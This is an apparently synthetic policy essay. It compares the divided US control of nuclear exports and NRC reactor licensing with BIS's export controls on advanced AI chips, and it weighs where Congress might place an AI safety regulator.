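# Divided US control of nuclear exports and domestic licensing as a precedent for AI chip oversight

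## How the United States divides control of nuclear exports and reactor safety

Several federal agencies share control of civil nuclear technology in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses commercial reactors and regulates their safety. A company that wants to sell nuclear technology abroad may need permission from the NRC, the Department of Energy, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or all three, and the State Department takes part in most of those decisions. The arrangement dates from 1975, and Congress established most of its present form in 1978.

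BIS already controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a new AI safety agency would have to work alongside an existing export-control system. The nuclear case is an imperfect precedent for this kind of split authority, in which one agency regulates safety at home and others control exports of the same technology, because the nuclear safety regulator also licenses a large share of nuclear exports. Hardly anyone has written on this exact comparison, so most lessons for AI are inferences from the nuclear record, and they depend on correctly identifying which agency decides what.

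### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), did nearly all the work of regulating nuclear exports and reactor safety. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to put the wartime bomb program under civilian control, and opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. From then on the AEC had the conflicting jobs of promoting the nuclear industry and deciding whether the industry's reactors were safe enough to run.

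Critics argued that promoting nuclear power made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a weaker safety regulator. Because it counted reactor orders as successes, it had a reason to avoid scrutiny that might delay them. The complaint gained force in 1972 and 1973, when the AEC held long hearings on emergency core cooling (the systems that flood a reactor's core with water if the normal coolant escapes) and some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the AEC's assumptions. The 1973 oil crisis added a separate reason to break up the AEC. The Nixon and Ford administrations wanted one agency for all energy research, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start.

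Congress served both purposes with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. A new research agency took the laboratories, the weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power, and the Department of Energy absorbed it in 1977. The NRC opened in January 1975 with the licensing and safety work. Its domestic remit now takes in power reactors, research reactors, fuel plants, medical and industrial uses of radioactive material, transport, waste and decommissioning, according to the NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. (Some reactors get their authorization from other departments instead.)

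Under the 1954 Act, a company needed an AEC license to export a reactor or its fuel, much as it needed one to build a reactor at home. In 1974 Congress moved all of the AEC's licensing functions, including export licensing, to the NRC. The NRC therefore ruled on foreign sales from the start, although the argument for creating it had been mostly about accidents at American plants. The 1954 Act handled the sharing of know-how with foreign nuclear programs separately, through authorizations instead of licenses. That power stayed with the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear energy and eventually passed to the Secretary of Energy.

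The two divisions in this history should be treated as separate precedents because they seem to have arisen differently. Congress deliberately separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power after a long public argument. The division of export control between the NRC and the Department of Energy looks more like a by-product of which powers happened to take the form of a license, though this is an inference from the sequence of events and Congress did not describe it that way.

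Four years later, Congress deliberately addressed nuclear exports. In May 1974, India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports and set out in unusual detail how the agencies were to work together. Congress could have moved export licensing to the executive branch, but it left the licenses with the NRC and gave the President a way to authorize exports that the NRC had refused.

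The Act's second aim, which was in tension with the first, was for foreign buyers to regard the United States as a reliable supplier. Congress told the NRC to authorize exports "on a timely basis" once an application met the legal requirements. Much of the procedure's unusual structure comes from trying to meet both aims.

### Four agencies and their rules

The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* page divides control of civil nuclear exports among three agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material under 10 CFR Part 110. The department itself, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, controls assistance to foreign nuclear activities under 10 CFR Part 810. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls nuclear-related dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military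 or weapons uses, under the Export Administration Regulations.

Part 110 governs exports and imports of nuclear hardware. According to Steptoe, a law firm that advises reactor builders, it covers reactors, major reactor components, nuclear materials and certain other equipment. Some transactions need a specific license, which the exporter has to apply for. Others fall under a general license, a standing permission in the NRC's rules for a whole class of shipments.

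Part 810 covers know-how and services provided to foreign clients. It applies to technology for the part of the plant that makes steam from nuclear heat, and for making fuel, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. A standing permission, the general authorization, again covers low-risk cases, depending on the destination, the recipient and the activity. Otherwise, the company needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. The list of favored destinations changes with diplomacy. The Department of Energy added Thailand on 14 May 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported.

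Under Part 810, a company can export nuclear technology without shipping anything or sending information abroad. An engineer can export a controlled design by explaining it on a video call. A company also exports the design if it gives a foreign employee access to it in an American office, which lawyers call a deemed export. Steptoe warns that firms monitor physical shipments but overlook what their employees share in meetings, and that agencies can fine a firm for an unintentional violation.

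Congress set stricter rules for "sensitive nuclear technology", which is non-public information important to designing, building or running a plant that enriches uranium, reprocesses spent fuel or makes heavy water. These plants can produce bomb material or help to make it, so the Act attaches conditions to anything a buyer later builds with such information.

In 1978 Congress told the NRC to decide, after consulting State, Energy and Commerce, which reactor components and other items were especially important for export control because of their significance for nuclear explosives. The NRC licenses exports of those items, and Commerce controls all other items that a buyer could use for nuclear explosives. Commerce's jurisdiction therefore changes whenever the NRC changes its list, and Commerce formally has only a right to comment on the changes.

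US nuclear export rules draw on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries. The "Trigger List" covers items made for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods. Part 110 and Part 810 broadly follow the Trigger List, with Part 110 covering the items and Part 810 the technology behind them. The nuclear entries in Commerce's regulations follow the dual-use list. The American division therefore rests partly on a distinction that other supplier countries also accept.

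The State Department licenses none of this. Its main instrument comes earlier: the 123 agreement, a nuclear cooperation treaty in all but name, which section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act makes a precondition for certain exports, reactors among them. State negotiates it. The partner country must promise, among other things, to

- keep international safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on what it receives, and, if it has no nuclear weapons, on all its peaceful nuclear work;
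- use nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose;
- protect the material physically and pass nothing on without American consent;
- ask for American approval before it reprocesses or enriches the material, and, for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, before it chooses a place of storage;
- return the goods if the United States demands them after a nuclear test or a breach of safeguards.

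The President can exempt a country from any of these terms after finding that insisting on them would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. An agreement that covers reactors above a very small size must then be before Congress for at least sixty days of session. Even after an agreement takes effect, the NRC and the Department of Energy still decide whether to approve the exports made under it.

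### A reactor application under section 126

The 1978 Act added section 126 to the Atomic Energy Act. It governs NRC export licenses for reactors, plants that produce nuclear material, and the material itself, from natural uranium to plutonium. The procedure requires separate approvals from the executive branch and the NRC.

An exporter applies to the NRC, which must begin its review immediately while the executive branch reviews the same application. The NRC cannot issue a license until the Secretary of State reports the executive branch's judgment that the export would not be "inimical to the common defense and security." State coordinates that judgment, but it belongs to the executive branch as a whole, and Energy, Defense and Commerce give their views. In 1978 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also took part. It has since become part of State, and the current text of the law (*42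 USC 2155*, OpenJurist) no longer mentions it.

The executive branch has sixty days to judge an application after receiving it. The Secretary of State can extend this deadline on deciding that the national interest requires it, but must then notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses. With the judgment, the Secretary must address how far the export meets the legal criteria and whether the buyer's country has complied with its 123 agreement. The Secretary may also make diplomatic arguments, for instance that refusing the license would set back non-proliferation.

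Then comes the NRC's own decision. A favorable judgment from the executive branch does not oblige it to agree. It must find for itself, on a reasonable reading of the buyer's assurances and whatever else the government knows, that the export meets the criteria in section 127 of the Atomic Energy Act or their equivalent, together with any other legal requirement. There are six criteria:

1. IAEA safeguards will apply to the export and to nuclear material made with it.
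2. Nobody will use it for a nuclear explosive or for research on one.
3. The buyer will guard it adequately.
4. The buyer will not transfer it to another country without American approval.
5. The buyer will not reprocess the material without American approval.
6. If the export is sensitive nuclear technology, the same conditions will apply to what the buyer builds with it.

Section 128 added a stricter requirement that countries without nuclear weapons have safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, not only on the goods they buy from the United States. Congress delayed the requirement for eighteen months so that existing customers could adjust. The requirement led to the long dispute over fuel for India's Tarapur reactors.

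Of the six criteria the NRC applies, the third is about theft and sabotage, and the rest are about bombs. None concerns the chance that the reactor will have an accident, so a safety regulator is applying a test that has little to do with its main expertise. Although the NRC is independent, it must grant a license once it determines that the application meets the requirements, even if it thinks the sale unwise.

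Congress allowed the NRC to rely on the assurances and data that the State Department supplies instead of gathering its own intelligence. The commissioners can ask for more information, and they may visit the buyer's country but don't have to. They can also make one finding for a batch of similar exports to the same country, or find that nothing material has changed since the last approval, so routine fuel shipments don't each need a new inquiry.

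The Act also sets deadlines for the NRC. If the NRC has not decided on an application within sixty days of receiving a favorable executive branch judgment, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing. If it still has not decided after 120 days, the President may authorize the export by executive order on finding that further delay would be excessive. The NRC can postpone that date by opening proceedings for public participation or, within the first sixty days, by sending the executive branch further concerns or questions. The President must then wait until sixty days after the proceedings end or the executive branch has answered in full.

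Missing one of these deadlines never results in automatic approval. Instead, the agency must explain the delay or loses its exclusive authority over the decision. If every agency takes its full time and no deadline is extended, the President can first intervene 180 days after the application arrives. That figure is calculated from the deadlines, and actual review times may differ.

The President can also override an outright refusal. When the NRC cannot make the required findings, it must publish its decision with reasons, including any dissents, and send the application to the White House. The President may then authorize the export by executive order after determining that withholding it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or would otherwise endanger the common defense and security. The override does not overturn the NRC's findings, so a President can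 accept that the buyer's assurances fall short of the criteria and still conclude that refusing the export would do more damage.

The order goes to Congress with an explanation of why the export should go ahead despite the NRC's decision, and stays there for sixty days of "continuous session." This count excludes any adjournment of more than three days to a fixed date, so a summer recess can extend the period to several months. Under the 1978 text, Congress can block the export during that period by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the President does not sign.

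That last power is weaker than the statute suggests. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a veto that one house of Congress could use alone, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure and presenting it to the President. A concurrent resolution never goes to the President. The provision remains in section 126, but under the Court's reasoning Congress would probably have to pass an ordinary law to block an export, and then defeat the President's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. If so, the override leaves the President in a much stronger position than Congress intended in 1978.

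The executive branch thus has more power over exports than the NRC. The NRC cannot license an export without a favorable judgment from the executive branch, but the President can overrule a negative finding by the NRC, though only publicly.

### Concurrence and consultation

Most of the other relations between these agencies depend on whether one must consult another or obtain its concurrence. An agency that must *consult* another has to ask for its view but may then ignore it, while an agency that needs another's *concurrence* cannot go ahead without it. Descriptions of "interagency review" can easily obscure this difference, because they make all the agencies seem to take part in the decision.

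Section 57 b. of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Secretary of Energy to obtain the State Department's concurrence for authorizations under Part 810, but only to consult the NRC, Commerce and Defense. The NRC, which regulates nuclear safety, can therefore only comment on the export of the knowledge needed to build a reactor, although it can hold up the export of the reactor itself.

The two departments switch roles for 123 agreements. State negotiates them, and Energy must concur. The NRC again gives its views, which go to the President with the draft. The President must approve the agreement before it goes to Congress.

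Commerce has the most discretion under the 1978 Act, which calls only for "prior consultations, as required" with State, Energy, Defense and the NRC. A 1995 executive order gave State, Energy and Defense, but not the NRC, the right to review license applications submitted to Commerce and to appeal decisions through a series of interagency committees. This gives the three departments more power than consultation does, but not a veto.

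| Decision | Who decides | Whose agreement the decider needs | Whom the decider consults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, major components, nuclear material (Part 110) | NRC | Executive branch, reported by State | Energy, Defense and Commerce give their views to State |
| Technology and assistance (Part 810) | Secretary of Energy | State | NRC, Commerce, Defense |
| Dual-use items (Export Administration Regulations) | BIS | None under the 1978 Act | State, Energy, Defense, NRC |
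| 123 agreement | President, on a text that State negotiates | Energy | NRC |

State has a veto or something close to it in every row except Commerce's. The NRC has one in the first row only.

Congress foresaw that so many agencies would get in each other's way. It prescribed almost the same measures for NRC licenses, Part 810 authorizations and later approvals under 123 agreements: procedures that all the agencies accept, deadlines for giving views with a named official responsible for each, a coordinating authority to monitor pending cases, a settled route for appeals, and frequent meetings. It wanted officials to identify controversial cases early and to tell applicants at the start what every agency would need from them. These measures seem to respond to earlier problems. Congress set a specific number of days for the government's answer only for NRC licenses. For Part 810, it told the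 Department of Energy to set deadlines but did not specify their length.

The routes also differ in how much outsiders can see. The NRC must publish dissenting opinions and record its votes. It must also allow public participation when it finds that this would serve the public interest and help it decide, but it does not have to hold a trial-type hearing. The corresponding provision for Energy Department authorizations protects the applicant's trade secrets and does not mention public hearings.

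### One reactor sale, three approvals

A single project can fall under all three regimes, as Steptoe notes. An American company would face all three if it sold a power reactor to a utility in a country that has a 123 agreement with the United States but is not on the Department of Energy's list of generally authorized destinations.

The company shares design data first, because the utility's engineers need to see how the reactor works and ask questions before the utility can judge the bid. This is a transfer of nuclear technology under Part 810, so the company applies to the Department of Energy for a specific authorization. The Secretary of Energy must determine that the transfer would not be inimical to the interest of the United States, with the State Department's concurrence and after consulting the NRC, Commerce and Defense. Since May 2026, a company selling to a utility in Thailand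 could probably rely on the general authorization for ordinary reactor technology instead of applying individually.

The NRC's export rules class the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core, with complete reactors, so its export must go through the full section 126 process. The executive branch gives its judgment, and the NRC makes its own findings. If the NRC cannot make those findings, the case goes to the President and Congress. The first load of fuel also needs an NRC license. Thailand's place on Energy's list would not affect these exports, because the list covers technology, not hardware.

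The order also includes instruments. Some of the plant's pressure gauges, for example, might be precise enough for use in a uranium enrichment plant. Because they aren't made only for reactors, Commerce controls their export, and the company needs a license from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unless an exception in the regulations applies.

The company must therefore seek approval from the same government three times for the same buyer. It has to show different things each time, and approval by one agency does not bind the others. Design data usually leave the country long before any equipment does, so the NRC, the only one of these agencies outside the President's departments, decides after the know-how has gone. If the NRC then declined to license the vessel, it would stop the plant but not recover the knowledge. No source makes this point, but it follows from how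 the rules divide the sale and from Steptoe's account of when each kind of transfer happens.

US control continues after the sale. If the utility later wants to reprocess its spent fuel, the Department of Energy decides, again with the State Department's concurrence and after consulting the NRC and the Department of Defense. The NRC licensed the export on the assurance that the buyer would ask first, but it has only an advisory role in the decision.

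### The NRC's 2026 export rule

The NRC is revising Part 110. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale within eighteen months. The rewrite includes a rule called "Revisions to Export Requirement." In its regulatory priorities, the NRC said the rule was meant to streamline Part 110, and called the changes deregulatory, with expected savings for itself and for industry. An NRC announcement of 20 May 2026 repeated the aim in a single line. Neither document sets out the amendments.

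The date for the final rule has slipped several times. In December 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit group that promotes advanced reactors, listed it as 30 January 2026. By March the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* page listed 18 June, and the date later moved to 27 August. On 1 September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) still did not list the rule as completed. It remains unconfirmed whether the NRC has issued the rule since then, and what it changed.

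The NRC planned to go straight to a final rule, and its table shows no deadline for public comment, whereas most of the larger rewrites in the program were first issued as proposals. The most likely explanation is that federal law exempts foreign affairs functions from the usual comment process. The route with the most public procedure for individual licenses may therefore get new rules with very little public procedure.

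The content of the 2026 rule may come from an older staff proposal, though nothing published connects the two. In *Rulemaking Plan for the Implementation of Changes to Reflect Advanced Reactor Export Licensing Considerations*, David Skeen, as head of the NRC's international office, asked the commissioners for permission to change the export rules so that they covered advanced reactors more clearly. He gave predictability as the main benefit, since exporters of new designs could not be sure how the NRC would treat their equipment.

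Whatever the rule contains, the NRC can change only what Congress left to it. It can widen the general licenses, simplify applications, or revise the list of components it controls. Items removed from that list would move to Commerce's control. The NRC cannot eliminate the executive branch's judgment, the NRC's own findings under section 127, or the President's power to override the NRC, because the Atomic Energy Act establishes all three.

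## Who controls AI chips now, and what an AI safety regulator would add

A company exporting AI chips needs a license from only one agency, the Commerce Department's BIS. BIS licenses exports of advanced chips, the servers that contain them and the machines that make them, and it would also license the pressure gauges in a reactor sale. The contrast with nuclear power is sharper inside the United States, where a utility needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, but no federal agency has to approve the training of an AI model of any size on safety grounds.

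BIS gets its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, BIS keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The Act also lets BIS put new rules into effect without first announcing them and taking comments, as agencies usually must. The foreign direct product rule, a BIS regulation, extends the controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without it, BIS would have little control over the industry, since factories in Taiwan make most of the leading American designs.

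The 1995 executive order that lets the State, Defense and Energy Departments review Commerce licenses also covers chips. A President can amend that order, whereas Congress set the NRC's role in nuclear exports by statute. Every agency involved in licensing chip exports also answers to the President, so none of them can refuse an export as independently as the NRC can.

### How BIS classifies a chip

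BIS classifies chips mainly by how powerful they are. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090 on its control list, and computers containing them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different number format.

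Under thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-center chip belongs in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from wiring together many small chips that each fall just under the main limit. A lower class covers chips that come close to these figures.

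BIS can't use these numbers to distinguish a chip for a weapons laboratory from one for a bank. Nuclear regulators can often distinguish military from civilian use by the item itself, because some items, such as reactor pressure vessels, have only one purpose. For chips, BIS has to rely on the destination, the customer and, since November 2026, what the customer does with the computing power.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

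The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions over the next two years. A week before the Biden administration left office, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system, soon known as the AI diffusion rule, that divided countries into three groups. Companies could ship chips to a group of close allies without a license. License applications for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial. For every other country, BIS would presume approval until the country's total reached a set quantity of chips, and refuse applications after that.

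Large cloud companies could avoid applying country by country by becoming "universal validated end users." In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. BIS intended these limits to influence where the industry located its chips, as well as to control exports. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries.

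The rule covered AI models as well as hardware. BIS created a new entry, 4E091, for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Exporters would have needed a BIS license to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model was trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best public ones.

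After protests from the industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Some of it restated older guidance, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

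The promised replacement stalled inside the administration. In early March 2026 Commerce said it was debating new rules that would look nothing like Biden's "burdensome" framework. Within about a week it had withdrawn its latest draft. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a former official who attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration about AI dominance and national security. People who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. The executive branch took a year and a half to settle its own rule even with one licensing agency and no independent regulator, which suggests that having a single licensing agency does not guarantee quick decisions.

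### Case-by-case licenses for China

While the wider framework was stalled, President Trump changed the policy on China himself. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to Chinese buyers in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. BIS turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits admit the two chips in the announcement and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The exporter must certify, among other things, that

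- American customers will not wait longer for the same chip because of the sale;
- the sale will not divert factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chip's performance before it ships.

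Most of these conditions protect American supply. The laboratory test only confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter's application states. Nobody has to assess what kind of AI system the buyer could train. The security conditions cover who gets access to the chips but not how safely anyone uses them.

BIS's January rule relaxed controls on chip exports to China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries. A Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

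Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." This argument is promotional, and it comes from the agency that grants the licenses. Critics of the AEC objected to much the same combination of promotion and licensing before 1974, although their concern was reactor accidents. Export controllers have long weighed commercial interests, however, and there is a serious case that Chinese dependence on American chips is good for American security.

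### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The most recent change extends BIS's control from the shipment of chips to some of their uses. For years a Chinese company that could not import a chip could lawfully rent time on the same chip in a third country. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

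The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that opening. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. The bureau reviews these applications case by case. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

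Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Sites that an operator runs as a single linked system count together toward it. The threshold is low for frontier AI. At 16-bit precision and full utilization, that much hardware would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure the diffusion rule used to identify the most advanced models. The license requirement will therefore also cover many customers who only want to run existing models or train modest ones. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

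The obligation can also arise long after a sale. If a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a license. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions." The closest nuclear parallel is a foreign government's promise, in a 123 agreement, to ask for American consent before reprocessing spent fuel, but BIS has imposed the chip duty on companies by regulation.

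The rule also requires companies to get licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt if the seller files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor, so Commerce can do this without consulting the State Department. BIS also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, but kept an exception for chip supply chains and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

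The legal structure does not fully show who made these decisions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury is not one of the three departments that the 1995 order names to review license applications. For this rule at least, BIS seems to have supplied the legal authority for a policy that others drafted. A proposal to place an AI safety regulator "beside BIS" therefore also has to account for the White House and Treasury.

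### What BIS tried to do at home

BIS has also been involved in domestic AI oversight, under a different law. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could be used to cause serious harm. The companies were to report on their training runs, how they protected the models, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

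The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President steer industry for national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the demand to section 705 of that Act, which allows the government to gather information from companies. BIS had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, so continuous reporting by AI developers was new. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether the Act allowed it, arguing among other things that Congress had passed the law to increase production, not restrict it. The memorandum dismisses those arguments as legally dubious but agrees that using the Act this way in peacetime was unusual.

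Commerce was demanding some reports by January 2024. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. A company would have had to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same applied to a company with a computing cluster connected by fast networking and capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. BIS would then have sent questions about security and testing, which the company would have had thirty days to answer.

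The cluster threshold in the proposed reporting rule was roughly 70 to 130 times the one that BIS now applies under its November rule to foreign data centers serving Chinese companies, depending on the assumed numerical precision. Under the reporting rule, the government would have learned what the few largest developers were doing, while the November rule is meant to deny computing power to particular customers. Neither would have let BIS stop an American company from training or releasing a model because the model was unsafe.

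President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and there is no sign that BIS ever finalized the reporting rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but not necessarily the power to do so, because Commerce held its authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act through an older executive order. But the Act was temporary, and its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. A reporting system on this basis could end with a change of President or a missed renewal, unlike the NRC's licensing powers, which rest on permanent law.

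In its memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI divides full oversight of advanced AI into three jobs: tracking and licensing hardware, tracking and licensing the creation of models, and licensing the spread of models. BIS does a large part of the hardware job for foreign customers. It can do little about the spread of models, since its regulations generally don't apply to software that a developer publishes for anyone to use. On the creation of models, the November rule concerns exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, and it certainly doesn't cover an American company training a model there. The institute concluded that comprehensive oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

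### Where Congress might put an AI safety authority

Senators have made several proposals for where to put such an authority. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body that would license and audit developers of advanced AI. Under a separate heading, they called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China and other adversaries. They did not say how the new body would work with BIS. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the NRC's domestic role, although it gave the new body no vote on exports.

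In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for AI oversight without choosing an agency to run it. They listed an interagency coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as options. The framework covered only extreme risks, from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer would notify the oversight body before training such a model and need a license before releasing it.

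Their framework covered hardware more extensively than the other proposals. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. BIS now requires similar checks from exporters and foreign data centers. If Congress gave the domestic duty to another agency, a large cloud company could have to vet the same customer twice, under two definitions of "suspicious". The framework mentioned BIS as a source of expertise for Commerce if Congress chose that department.

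In December 2024, Romney and colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. One cabinet secretary would have overseen both AI safety and chip exports, so disputes between the two could have stayed within a single department. That is much closer to the old AEC than to the arrangement since 1975.

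Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have the Energy Department set up a testing program for models above the same 10^26 threshold. Developers would have to take part, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, before they could deploy a model. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within a year. The bill uses computing power only to decide which models it covers. It would not give the department control over chips or data centers, and it would not change BIS's export licensing.

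The choice of agency matters more for exports than these texts suggest, because the 1995 order gives only some agencies the right to review license applications. Energy already reviews those for chips, so an evaluation program there could pass its findings to colleagues who have a formal say over exports. An office in Commerce would be in the same department as BIS but would have no guarantee of influence over it. An independent agency would have no role in chip licensing unless Congress or the President gave it one, so the most independent safety regulator could have the least say over exports. None of the proposals here draws this distinction between agencies.

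### The Super Intelligence Force

None of these proposals has produced a federal AI safety regulator. The closest equivalent has been the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It was set up to test models by agreement with their developers, without the power to license models or block their release. Policy since then has continued to rely on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security whose stated aim, according to Lawfare's summary, was to work "collaboratively with the private sector", chiefly on protecting computer systems and intellectual property.

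At the end of September, the President hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. Days later, on 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office among the group's members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to the President and the White House chief of staff.

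The Force's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that the President had not said what powers it would have. It could hardly become a licensing body without an act of Congress. It might still affect chip exports, since a group of this rank could settle disputes like the one that apparently sank the March draft. Bessent's department directed the November rule six weeks after the group's creation, but no report connects the Force with the rule, so any influence on exports is conjecture. Because its mandate is both to promote American leadership and to protect the public, it looks more like a White House coordinating committee than an NRC for AI.

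The table compares the main nuclear functions with their nearest equivalents for compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) as of December 2026.

| Nuclear function | Who holds it | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing reactors at home and regulating their safety | NRC | None |
| Licensing exports of reactors, major components and nuclear material | NRC, after a favorable executive branch judgment | BIS, for advanced chips and servers; State, Defense and Energy review applications |
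| Authorizing transfers of technology and assistance | Energy, with State's concurrence | BIS, for chip technology; no dedicated control on model weights since November 2026 |
| Licensing dual-use items | BIS | BIS; advanced chips are themselves dual-use items |
| Refusing an export independently of the President | NRC, subject to presidential override | None |
| Negotiating the agreement that must precede certain exports | State, with Energy's concurrence | None |
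| Approving sensitive later uses abroad, such as reprocessing | Energy, with State's concurrence | BIS, for foreign data centers that begin serving Chinese companies on a large scale |

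## Three views on who should decide exports of a dangerous technology

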